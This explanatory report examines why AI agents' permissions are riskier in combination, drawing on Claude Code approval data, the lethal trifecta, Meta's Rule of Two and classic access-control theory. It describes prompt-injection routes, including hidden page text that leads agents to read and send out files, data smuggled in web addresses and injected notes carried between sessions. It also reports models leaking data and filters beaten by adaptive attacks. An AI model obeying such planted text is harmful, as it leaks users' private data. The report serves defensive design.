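J3016 can give a driving feature one level because the driving task has the same parts on every trip, but an agent's task changes with each request. With permission to write files and use email, the wholesaler's agent might handle the price list alone but need a person for most of a contract negotiation. Its autonomy has no single value until someone specifies the task. *Soei* partly solves this by granting a level for a class of tasks, based on test results. It lowers that level if results worsen, whereas a driving feature doesn't lose its level by performing badly.

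Counting permissions is also misleading, because one permission can include many others. Permission to run code usually lets an agent write files. With network access and the right credentials, the code can also send email, change calendars and update databases. An agent with that one permission may be able to do more than an agent with ten narrow ones. Permission to send email might cover any address or only existing customers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting which tools an agent has, when it uses them, what it uses them on, how much data it gets back and what it can delegate to other agents.

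A Level 2 system always has a driver whose job is to supervise it, but an agent may also work with nobody watching. When the wholesaler's agent edits the list and sends the notice, someone still has to check for wrong prices. No standard requires the manager to do so, and she may be at lunch, in which case only the agent can catch a mistake.

This makes the agent with both permissions hard to place on the driving scale. It can finish the job with nobody present, which resembles Level 4, but it may be no better than a Level 2 system at detecting its own mistakes. An office manager can remove a person from a task by granting two permissions and not requiring approval, whereas turning on two Level 1 features can't bring a car to Level 4.

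### Permissions and approvals in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has separate controls for what it may do and when it must ask for approval. In manual mode, it can have permission to run commands but still need the user's approval for each one. The user can write a rule that allows certain commands without a prompt, or start a session in a mode that bypasses the prompts. With the same tools, the user can go from approving each action to stepping in only when something goes wrong.

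Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have run in "auto mode" unless users or administrators chose another default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky ones, checks each tool call and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Claude Code returns to manual approvals if it can't make progress after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In October, Anthropic said auto mode would soon become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans.

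Auto mode increases autonomy because fewer actions wait for a person's approval, but it can also narrow what the agent can do. The classifier never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Users can easily turn a narrow permission into a broad one through the rules they write. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing commands. It says 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed programs such as Python to run any code, which has nearly the same effect. Auto mode ignores these broad rules while it is on. Clicking "don't ask again" also blurs the difference between permissions and approvals, because it turns consent to one action into consent to future ones.

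OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has several modes, including Auto-review and Full Access. A list of either product's tools therefore wouldn't show how involved its user is.

### How people use approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined whole Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls made through the company's public API, which other developers use to build agents. A Claude model classified the data, and the researchers checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

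In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise: new users approve actions one at a time, while experienced users watch and step in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more corrections. People who continue for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people learning that they could change the default.

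A missing permission can bring a person back into the task. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it was to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to request missing credentials or access in 12 per cent, and to get approval or confirmation in 11 per cent. Granting every permission in advance would prevent some of these interruptions but wouldn't settle what the user wanted.

People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of sampled tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent of those on highly complex ones. About 0.8 per cent of the sampled actions appeared irreversible; Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 calls out of nearly a million, so requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt agents far less often than requiring it for every action. However, file edits make up much of the sample, and an agent that mainly writes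 to customers would need approval much more often.

The researchers also had Claude score the calls for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. An agent can therefore work with less direction on a harmless task than on a sensitive one.

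These figures don't show whether adding permissions increases autonomy. Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate calls through its public interface into sessions, so it couldn't see how agents using that interface combined their tools. The Claude Code figures show changes as users gain experience, not as they grant more permissions. Claude also sometimes classified calls as involving a person when nobody was involved, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

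Requiring approval may also make a person's contribution look larger than it is. By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests were probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, perhaps because a plan gives them more to judge than a single command.

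Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. However, Anthropic was testing a feature it sells, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. A classifier could also score well on this test by blocking too many commands of every kind, and these results don't show how often auto mode blocks safe ones.

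The decline during a session is harder to dismiss. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after at least 50 prompts. A manager who has to approve 200 price notices one by one may face the same problem. By the hundredth, she could be approving them without reading, and a wrong price would reach the customer almost as easily as if the agent didn't need her approval.

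## When are permissions riskier together than apart?

Permissions are riskier together when a harm takes several steps and each permission allows a different one. For example, an agent must be able to both read private records and send email to leak the records by email. Giving one agent both permissions makes that leak possible, even if a person still does as much of the work as before.

### An invoice assistant with three permissions

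Suppose an office manager's invoice agent can read customers' private payment records and send email without her approval, so it finds late payers and reminds them by itself. She then lets it read messages sent to the firm's email address. The reminders don't depend on those messages, so her share of that job and the agent's autonomy in it stay the same. But anyone who knows the address can now send text that the agent will read. If it mistakes part of a stranger's message for an instruction, it could look up a customer's records and email them to the stranger, using only permissions the manager gave it.

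The table shows how information flows under each combination of the three permissions. It is based on the assumptions that outsiders wrote none of the text in the records, that the incoming messages contain nothing confidential, and that whatever the assistant tells the manager stays in the office.

| Permissions | Flow of information | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nothing, through these tools |
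| Private records | Records to manager | The assistant misreports a record |
| Incoming messages | Outsider to manager | An outsider misleads the manager through a false summary |
| Sending email | Manager to recipients | The assistant sends a mistaken message |
| Records and incoming messages | Records and outsider's text to manager | An outsider influences what the assistant looks up, but the records stay in the office |
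| Records and sending email | Records to recipients | The assistant sends a record to the wrong customer, but no outsider can direct it |
| Incoming messages and sending email | Outsider's text to recipients | An outsider gets the firm's address to send a false message, but it contains no private records |
| All three | Outsider's text to assistant, then records to outsider | An outsider obtains private records |

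Each pair of permissions allows something that neither allows alone. For example, a stranger who can influence the assistant's outgoing mail can deceive customers in the firm's name. Only all the permissions together let an outsider choose which records to take and receive them.

Real permissions rarely separate this neatly. A firm's inbox usually holds both confidential letters and messages from strangers, so permission to read it gives access to both private data and outsiders' text. The payment records might also contain outside text, such as a comment that a customer typed into an online form.

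### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could control, such as a web page or an email.

The danger arises because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of text, and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from any in the email. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in content the agent will read, a technique Willison named *prompt injection*.

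The theft requires all three parts. Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing. Without untrusted content, the attacker cannot direct the agent, though the agent could still leak something by mistake. Without external communication, the agent may follow the attacker's instructions and collect the data, but it cannot send the data out.

Willison lists attacks that researchers had reported against more than a dozen products by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which supports the idea that removing one part of the combination is enough to stop an attack. The attacks worked on products in public use, but the list doesn't show how many customers lost data.

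Users who assemble their own set of tools don't get this protection, because no single vendor controls the whole combination. They may also complete the trifecta with fewer tools than they expect. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an agent with one tool for fetching web pages and another for converting files to plain text. When the user asked for a summary of a page, text hidden in that page could lead the agent to read a local file and send its contents out over the network. The web tool supplied both the untrusted content and the means of sending data out. Each action looked valid on its own, so the theft could be detected only by examining the whole sequence.

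The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files could do serious damage without leaking any data, so a set of permissions that avoids the trifecta isn't necessarily safe.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a firm's agent has 20 permissions and a reviewer checks each one separately. The permissions form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. At ten minutes per check, the single permissions take 3 hours and 20 minutes, while the pairs and triples would take about 222 hours. A 21st permission would add 20 pairs and 190 triples. The original 20 form 1,048,555 combinations of two or more, so the reviewer faces the same difficulty as engineers looking for interactions between car features.

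Most small combinations are harmless, because permissions create a new danger only if one can feed into another and the result matters to someone. For example, letting an agent convert currencies, resize images and check the weather creates no obvious new danger.

Suppose four of the 20 permissions give access to private data, three bring in untrusted content, two send information out, and the other eleven do none of these. Then 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 triples complete the trifecta, or about 2 per cent of the 1,140. The reviewer can find them by sorting the 20 permissions into roles, without examining any triples. But this shortcut works only for kinds of harm that someone has already described.

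The low share of dangerous triples understates the risk, because an agent usually holds all of its permissions at once. Any larger selection that includes one of the 24 triples is also dangerous. Of all possible selections from these 20 permissions, 15/16 include at least one that reaches private data, 7/8 include at least one that brings in untrusted content, and 3/4 include at least one that sends information out. Multiplying these shows that about 62 per cent contain the whole trifecta. That share rises with the size of the selection, from a minority of small sets to most large ones.

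### Risky combinations among real tools

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) counted how many publicly available tools could play each part. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers, which are programs that offer one or more tools through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting AI applications to tools). A language model read the tools' descriptions and marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky. The researchers then had an AI application run those tools, using planted artificial secrets where possible, and three people checked the results.

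This confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7 per cent. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could reach private data and 190 could send information out. Only two could do all three. The true totals may be higher, because about 30 per cent of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily obtain, and others didn't run reliably.

By these counts, three tools picked at random would cover all the parts of the trifecta only about once in 1,200 tries, and most of those cases would include one of the two all-purpose tools. But people choose tools that are useful together. Zhao and colleagues compared models and AI applications using a combination of tools for fetching web pages, reading files and sending Gmail messages, which they consider a typical office set-up.

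To test whether such combinations leak data, the researchers first built ten sets of three tools, with one tool for each part of the trifecta, and planted instructions in content that the agent would read. They then made a routine request, such as asking for the contents of a web page, and let the agent act without approvals. Nine of the ten sets leaked data in at least one of their ten trials, and 36 of the 100 trials leaked data overall. The set that never leaked combined a web reader, a work-planning tool and a tool for naming music collections. The researchers think the agent was less likely to use such unrelated tools together.

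The permissions made leaks possible, but how often data leaked depended strongly on the model. With the same permissions in the office set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 trials, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked nothing in 75 trials each. The trials used only three styles of planted text, and a persistent attacker might have found one that worked on the stronger models.

None of these numbers measures how often thieves steal data through real agents. The census counts what tools can do, and the trials took place on the researchers' own equipment with nobody reviewing the agent's actions.

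### Information that becomes secret when compiled

Governments faced a related problem long before AI agents existed. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out a uniform system for classifying US national security information. NASA's rule for applying the order, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified items. The collection must reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's classification standards and that no item reveals on its own.

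The additional association is a fact about how the items are connected. For example, a staff directory might list an engineer as a specialist in infrared sensors, a travel record might place her at a launch site every week in March, and a public schedule might show a satellite launch there in April without giving its purpose. Someone who read all three could infer that the satellite probably carries an infrared sensor. No single document mentions both the satellite and the sensor, so a reviewer could correctly clear each one and still release the secret. A collection of unclassified documents becomes classified only if it reveals a connection that is itself sensitive, however many documents it contains.

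Unlike the lethal trifecta, this doesn't need an attacker. The agent can produce the sensitive fact by drawing a sensible conclusion while doing its job. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that prepares a weekly expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a search about whether non-compete agreements are valid, and a contact card for the lunch companion, who recruits for a competitor. It concludes that the user may be looking for another job and includes this in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

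The researchers built 1,000 artificial cases of this kind. Each had a harmless request, six available tools and a sensitive conclusion that answering the request didn't require. No single tool's output was enough to support the conclusion, but the combined outputs of two to five tools were. Each of six models chose which tools to use, received prepared outputs and wrote an answer. The models completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks on average and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 per cent of cases.

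That rate is very high, but the researchers designed every case to contain a revealing combination. They started with a sensitive conclusion, split it into fragments and placed each fragment in an output that the task required. The result shows what models tend to do when they have all the fragments. Qiao and colleagues say it doesn't estimate how often this happens in real use.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found a different pattern in systems of several agents working together. The researchers searched 179,098 instances and pairs for private information recoverable only by combining pieces, checked every apparent match by hand, and confirmed none. Private information did leak, but an agent had stated it outright and other agents had passed it on. Leaks through combination may therefore be rare when nobody has arranged the pieces to fit. This study also used generated data,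 so it doesn't establish how common such leaks are in real offices.

### What the proofs establish

Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that connecting secure systems can produce an insecure one. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) studies noninterference, the requirement that confidential activity must not affect what people without clearance can see. Two systems can each meet a version of this requirement, but the combined system can fail it.

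A greatly simplified example shows how permissions can be riskier together than apart. A masking device picks a random key digit and gives it to cleared staff. It then takes two secret digits, adds them to the key and publishes the last digit of the total. Because the key is random, the published digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, whatever the secrets are. A second device, also for cleared staff, takes a digit and returns the digit that brings it up to ten. It publishes nothing, so it can't reveal a secret by itself.

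Suppose someone feeds the key into the second device and sends the answer back to the masking device as one of its secret digits. If the key is 6, the answer is 4. The two add up to ten, which doesn't change the last digit, so the masking device publishes the other secret digit unmasked.

The leak depends on feedback, where a device's output comes back to it as input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that systems connected without feedback preserve noninterference, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. Agents use feedback constantly, since what one tool returns affects what the agent does with the next. Combined systems can still be secure. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a security property called restrictiveness, which a combined system has if all its parts have it.

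*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. Its model has a list of capabilities, a list of forbidden outcomes, and rules for which capabilities together produce something new. The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything that *A* can eventually reach. It is found by applying every rule whose requirements are all present, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome.

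The smallest counterexample has two capabilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, one forbidden outcome, *f*, and one rule, under which *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. Then

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}

cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}

cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

The two capabilities are safe separately but not together. The invoice assistant needs a similar rule with three requirements. If every rule had only one requirement, combining safe capabilities couldn't make them unsafe, because some single capability would be enough to reach anything the whole set could reach.

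The proof is short because it starts with the dangerous rule already in place. It establishes that checking components separately can't guarantee a safe combination, but it doesn't show how many real combinations are dangerous. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of failure for decades, and claims only to have formalized it for AI agents.

Rules with several requirements seem to be common. Spera found them in 42.6 per cent of 900 records of agents' tasks from two public benchmarks. Results from two more datasets are still pending. Most of these rules may be harmless. In Spera's travel example, an agent can offer a discounted package only after it has arranged a flight, a hotel and insurance.

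The model also assumes that somebody has listed all the relevant capabilities, rules and forbidden outcomes, and that removing a capability never makes a safe set unsafe. The second assumption is doubtful for real agents. If the invoice assistant loses permission to read the record of new payments, it may start sending payment demands to customers who have already paid.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes a similar assumption in a theorem about skills, which it treats as bundles of capabilities. If a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is safe, but the reverse doesn't follow. This version also accounts for order. Two skills with one capability each allow two arrangements when kept apart and four when combined, because the agent can also use both capabilities in either order. The order matters because an assistant can leak a record in an email only if it reads the record before sending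 the email.

If the assumptions of Spera's model hold, a reviewer needs to list only the *minimal unsafe sets*, which become safe if any one member is removed, and then check whether an agent's permissions include any of them. In the example with 20 permissions, there are 24 such sets. A reviewer can test whether a given set belongs on the list by computing its closure, then computing it again with each member left out in turn. Spera's own algorithm does each of these calculations quickly, so Spera seems to be mistaken in claiming that the test is coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case. The real difficulty is that the list can be very long. If a harm took ten steps and two different permissions could perform each step, those 20 permissions would form 1,024 minimal unsafe sets.

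Permission to run code creates a more basic problem, because nobody can list everything that code might do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent with a general-purpose computer will run a dangerous program. The proof imagines an agent that runs a harmless program and starts a dangerous one only if the harmless one finishes. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing whether the harmless program will ever finish, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can always find the answer, but it may take impractically long.

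This result rules out a method that works for every agent, but a reviewer can still check a particular agent with a few narrow tools. If the invoice assistant can only look up records and send messages from a fixed template to addresses already on file, the reviewer can work out where the information might go. Once the assistant can also run any program it writes, the reviewer can no longer work this out from a list of its permissions.

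## How can systems limit which permissions are used together?

A system can keep permissions separate by never giving them to the same person or agent, by preventing their use in the same session, or by tracking what each person or agent has already accessed. Session limits are easy to state and suit AI agents well. But files and messages outlast the session that produced them, so harm can still build up over several sessions that each follow the rules.

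### Separating duties

An employee who can both create and approve purchase orders can approve a fake one and keep the money. If the firm gives the two jobs to different people, they would have to conspire to commit this fraud, and a conspiracy is more likely to be discovered. This principle is called *separation of duty*. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) describes several ways for computers to enforce it.

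Systems that limit which permissions are used together build on *role-based access control*, in which an administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as cashier, and assigns people to those roles. Someone starting work opens a session and activates some of their roles. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the permissions available in a session as the union of those attached to its active roles. The combination rule for driving features also takes a union, and neither union forbids anything.

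Ferraiolo and colleagues therefore add two kinds of limit. Each specifies a set of roles and a number *n*, which is at least 2:

- Static separation of duty: no user may hold *n* or more roles from the set.
- Dynamic separation of duty: no session may activate *n* or more roles from the set, even if the user holds them all.

For cars, the static limit would mean selling each car with adaptive cruise control or lane centering, but never both. The dynamic limit would allow both in one car but let the driver use only one at a time, so the two could never combine to produce Level 2 operation.

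In one of the standard's examples of a dynamic limit, an employee is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor, and supervisors approve corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. The employee has to stop acting as a cashier before acting as a supervisor. A larger *n* loosens the limit. If a firm with four purchasing roles set *n* to 3, an employee could hold any two of them.

Simon and Zurko consider the static form too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles. They describe several looser forms. The table shows what each form would let a purchasing clerk do if processing an order means creating it and then approving it.

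| Form | Create one order and approve another | Create an order and approve it the next day | Correct an order she created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static: she can't hold both roles | No | No | Yes |
| Simple dynamic: she can't activate both roles at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Object-based: she can't act twice on the same order | Yes | No | No |
| Operational: her roles can't cover the whole task | No | No | Yes |
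| History-based: she can't do the whole task on the same order | Yes | No | Yes |

The simple dynamic form fails to stop the fraud in the middle column because the clerk can wait a day and change roles. The object-based form prevents this, but it also stops her from fixing her own typing mistakes. Only the history-based form stops the fraud without blocking harmless work.

Even a strict rule about which roles a person may hold together can fail to enforce the policy behind it. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri distinguish the policy, which requires at least a certain number of people to complete a sensitive task, from the exclusive roles that a system uses to enforce it. If an administrator adds the approval permission to the creator role, one person can complete the whole task without holding two exclusive roles.

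AI agents also weaken the principle. Ferraiolo and colleagues define users as human beings for simplicity, though they note that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". They recommend giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests to make collusion less likely. Two agents running on the same model lack those differences, and the same planted text could mislead both. Splitting the work between them helps only if that text can't pass from one to the other.

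### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a dynamic limit to AI agents. It concerns three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state, for example by deleting a file or booking a room, or communicate externally.

An agent with any two of these in a session may act without a person's approval. If it needs all three, Meta requires supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check. In the notation for roles, this is a dynamic limit on the set {A, B, C} with *n* = 3, plus an exception for supervised agents.

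These properties resemble the lethal trifecta, but C also covers damage that doesn't involve a leak. The rule's name comes partly from a security guideline for the Chromium browser, first added in 2019. The guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, is that code should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

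One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant open to the public. It searches the web, which gives it A, and uses the customer's private information to make bookings, which gives it B. Meta restricts C by requiring a person to confirm every action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. The assistant can also open only web addresses supplied by trusted sources, not ones it has constructed itself. This second restriction matters because a web address can carry data. If an attacker used planted text to make the assistant add the customer's passport number to the attacker's web address, opening the page would send the attacker the number.

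This assistant can still pay deposits, so it retains part of C. Meta classifies it as having only A and B because a person has to confirm each action. The classification therefore depends on approvals as well as permissions, and Meta warns that the design can fail if a user confirms a warning blindly.

An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session. It might browse the internet with A and C, then lose the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. This switch has to be one-way, because text from the web is still in the model's context and might contain instructions to send out whatever the agent reads next. Meta's example only mentions disabling communication, but if the agent could still alter the internal systems, the same text might lead it to delete something.

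The rule's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". In an update to his post *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected that untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

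The reply keeps the rule intact but makes it harder to apply. An agent that reads strangers' messages and sends email in the firm's name seems to have only A and C. But an outsider could use the agent to deceive customers, so the firm's email account should probably count as a sensitive system, which gives the agent all three properties. Someone has to make this judgement for every system the agent can reach, and if they wrongly decide that a system isn't sensitive, a dangerous agent can appear to follow the rule.

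Other pairs can cause harm without an attacker. Meta's coding agent has B and C, so it can change production systems with little human involvement, and a mistake there could do serious damage. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to giving agents only the access they need.

Meta intends the Rule of Two to apply until agents can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Recent tests suggest that this is some way off. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper Willison describes, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Original reports put attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Prompt Guard, a filter that Meta recommends alongside the rule, let through 26 per cent of fixed attacks and 94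 per cent of automated adaptive ones. Participants in a 500-person competition got past every defence. A limit on permissions still works when the filter fails, because the agent lacks a permission it needs to complete the attack.

### Why a session is a weak boundary

Starting a new session clears the model's context but not the files it has saved. Suppose an office manager runs her invoice assistant with different permissions on different days. On Monday, it can read payment records and write files, and it saves a list of late payers in a shared folder. On Tuesday, it can read strangers' messages, open the shared folder and send email. A stranger writes to the assistant, telling it to send him everything in the folder, and it emails him the list.

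Monday's session had properties B and C. Tuesday's seemed to have only A and C, because nobody had marked the folder as private. A defender of the Rule of Two could fairly reply that Tuesday's session had all three, since the folder held private data. But to recognise this, the system has to track where each file's contents came from, and a limit on sessions doesn't do that by itself.

Planted instructions can also carry over between sessions. If the assistant saves notes from a web page on Monday, the notes might include a command hidden in the page. On Tuesday, in a session with access to private records, the assistant could treat the notes as its own earlier work and follow the command.

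Two agents can produce the same leak together if one reads the payment records and sends a summary to the other, which answers strangers' email. An administrator who checks their permissions separately finds that each agent has only two of the three properties, but together they have all three. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorized to take there. Both agents could therefore log in correctly at every step and still cause the leak.

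The role-based standard has a similar gap. Ferraiolo and colleagues write that dynamic limits apply "within or across" a user's sessions, but the property they define restricts each session separately. Under that definition, a clerk with two sessions open could activate the creator role in one and the approver role in the other.

An agent can use one permission to create a file that makes another permission dangerous a week later, even if the first has since been revoked. Driving features don't have this problem, because once a driver turns off cruise control, it leaves nothing behind for lane centering to use.

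### Rules that remember

A system can make permissions depend on what someone has already done. David Brewer and Michael Nash's 1989 Chinese Wall model does this for analysts who might advise competing companies. The model puts competitors in the same *conflict of interest class*. If a firm has files on one bank and two oil companies, the oil companies share a class and the bank has its own.

Under a Chinese Wall policy, the files an analyst may open depend on which files she has already opened. The University of Texas lecture *The Chinese Wall Policy* gives the rule that she may open a file only if it belongs to a company whose files she has already opened or to a conflict class (a group of competing companies) from which she has opened nothing. A new analyst may therefore open any file. Once she opens a file from one of two competing oil companies, she can no longer open the other's files,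 but she can still open a bank's.

A reading rule alone can't keep one oil company's secrets from an analyst who advises its competitor. Suppose one analyst advises the first oil company and the bank, while a colleague advises the second oil company and the bank. If the first analyst copies the first oil company's secrets into the bank's file, the colleague can read them there, although neither has opened a forbidden file. The model therefore also has a writing rule. An analyst can't write to one company's file while she can read unsanitized information about another company, meaning information that hasn't been disguised to hide which company it concerns.

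The writing rule closes the gap but severely restricts what analysts can write. An analyst who has opened both the bank's and the oil company's files can't write to either, because information from one could end up in the other.

For the invoice assistant, a similar rule would track every file with labels. Monday's list of late payers would stay labeled "private", and opening it on Tuesday would stop the assistant from emailing strangers. But labels tend to spread to new files. If the assistant has to treat everything it writes after reading one stranger's message as untrusted, it may soon have few trusted files left, and the manager will have to approve many actions or clear the labels by hand.

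The history takes little space to store. Simon and Zurko record it in a three-dimensional table that shows whether each user has performed each action on each object, and they describe this as a generalisation of the table used for the Chinese Wall. For five agents, ten kinds of action and 100,000 files, the table needs 5 million yes-or-no entries, or about 625 kilobytes at one bit each.

Deciding whose history to keep is harder. If each task gets a new agent, every agent starts with a blank record. Simon and Zurko addressed a similar problem with people who had several computer identities, and recommended grouping all the identities that belong to one user. Agents' records could likewise be kept under the person or firm they work for. That requires knowing whom each agent acts for, which OpenAI tells security teams to verify.

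### Checking combinations before installation

A system can also look for bad combinations of permissions before a program runs. William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel tried this with Android apps in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (2009). At the time, every app declared the permissions it needed before installation. Their program, Kirin, checked these declarations against nine rules.

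One of the rules banned a single permission, meant for debugging other apps, and the rest concerned combinations. For example, an app could not monitor the phone's state, record audio and use the internet, because with all three it could record calls and send them to an eavesdropper. Two other rules covered apps that could find the phone's location, use the internet and start whenever the phone was switched on, which would let them track the owner continuously.

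The researchers tested Kirin on 311 of the most popular apps in the official Android Market. Five of the apps it flagged had dangerous functions, and users should install them only with extreme caution. Another five had dangerous combinations of permissions but appeared to need them for what they offered, so about half the alarms were false, although these five apps made up only 1.6 per cent of the sample. The test is weak evidence of how many malicious apps Kirin would miss, because popular apps in an official store probably include few.

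Kirin also judged each app alone, so one app could record a call and pass the recording to another with internet access. Checking two agents separately has the same weakness.

Meta suggests similar labelling for agents, in which tools declare how they fit the Rule of Two so that the system can allow a call, refuse it or ask for approval. Android had an advantage because its operating system enforced a fixed set of permissions. An agent's tools come from many developers, and a tool described as a file converter may also have network access.

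### What a checker can work out in advance

Kirin's check was simple because an app's declared permissions didn't change afterward. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) point out that the Chinese Wall and dynamic separation of duty need rights that change while the system is in use. A checker then has to consider every right a person or program might gain later.

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman represented a system as a table with a row for each person or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table only if it already contains certain rights. For instance, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't have it.

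They proved that whether a right can leak is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every system. The proof uses the table to imitate a computer. Rights in the cells represent the computer's memory, commands carry out the steps of its program, and new rows and columns add memory when needed. A chosen right leaks only if the program finishes, and no algorithm can always predict whether a program will finish. For the same reason, no algorithm can always predict whether an agent's code will do harm.

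The result depends on allowing almost any set of commands. If no command can create new people, programs or objects, the table has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could search them all. For example, three programs, four files and two rights give 24 yes-or-no entries, which allow about 16.8 million states. The question also becomes decidable if each command makes only one basic change to the table.

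Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder used a narrower set of rules in the *take-grant model*, also published in 1976. If one program has a "take" right over another, it can acquire any right the other has. If it has a "grant" right, it can pass its own rights to the other. Programs can also create new objects and remove rights. When every party can act, one can obtain a right if a chain of take and grant rights connects it to a party that already has that right. Each link in the chain can point either way.

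To see why the direction doesn't matter, suppose agent Y can read the payroll and has a take right over agent X, but X has no rights over Y. X creates a shared folder and has take and grant rights over it. Y takes X's grant right over the folder and uses it to give the folder the right to read the payroll. X then takes that right from the folder, so the right has moved from Y to X even though only Y had power over the other agent.

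Finding such a chain takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network, so a checker can handle large systems. The check assumes that everyone along the chain cooperates, which may be too pessimistic for honest employees but is sensible for agents that might all read the same planted instructions.

Firms using agents should therefore control how permissions can change. A long but fixed list of permissions is easier to check than a short one that lets an agent install tools, create other agents or hand out credentials. Even for a fixed list, the check only establishes who can obtain a right, not what an agent will do with its rights.

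### Enforcing rules while an agent works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that controls how data moves during a task. CaMeL uses two language models and keeps the one that plans the work away from untrusted text.

Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to send a customer the document he requested in his last message. The planning model receives only her request. It writes a short program that finds the message, has a second model identify the document, fetches it and emails it to the customer. The second model reads the message but can't use any tools. Even if the message contains an instruction to delete the accounts, the program has no step for doing so.

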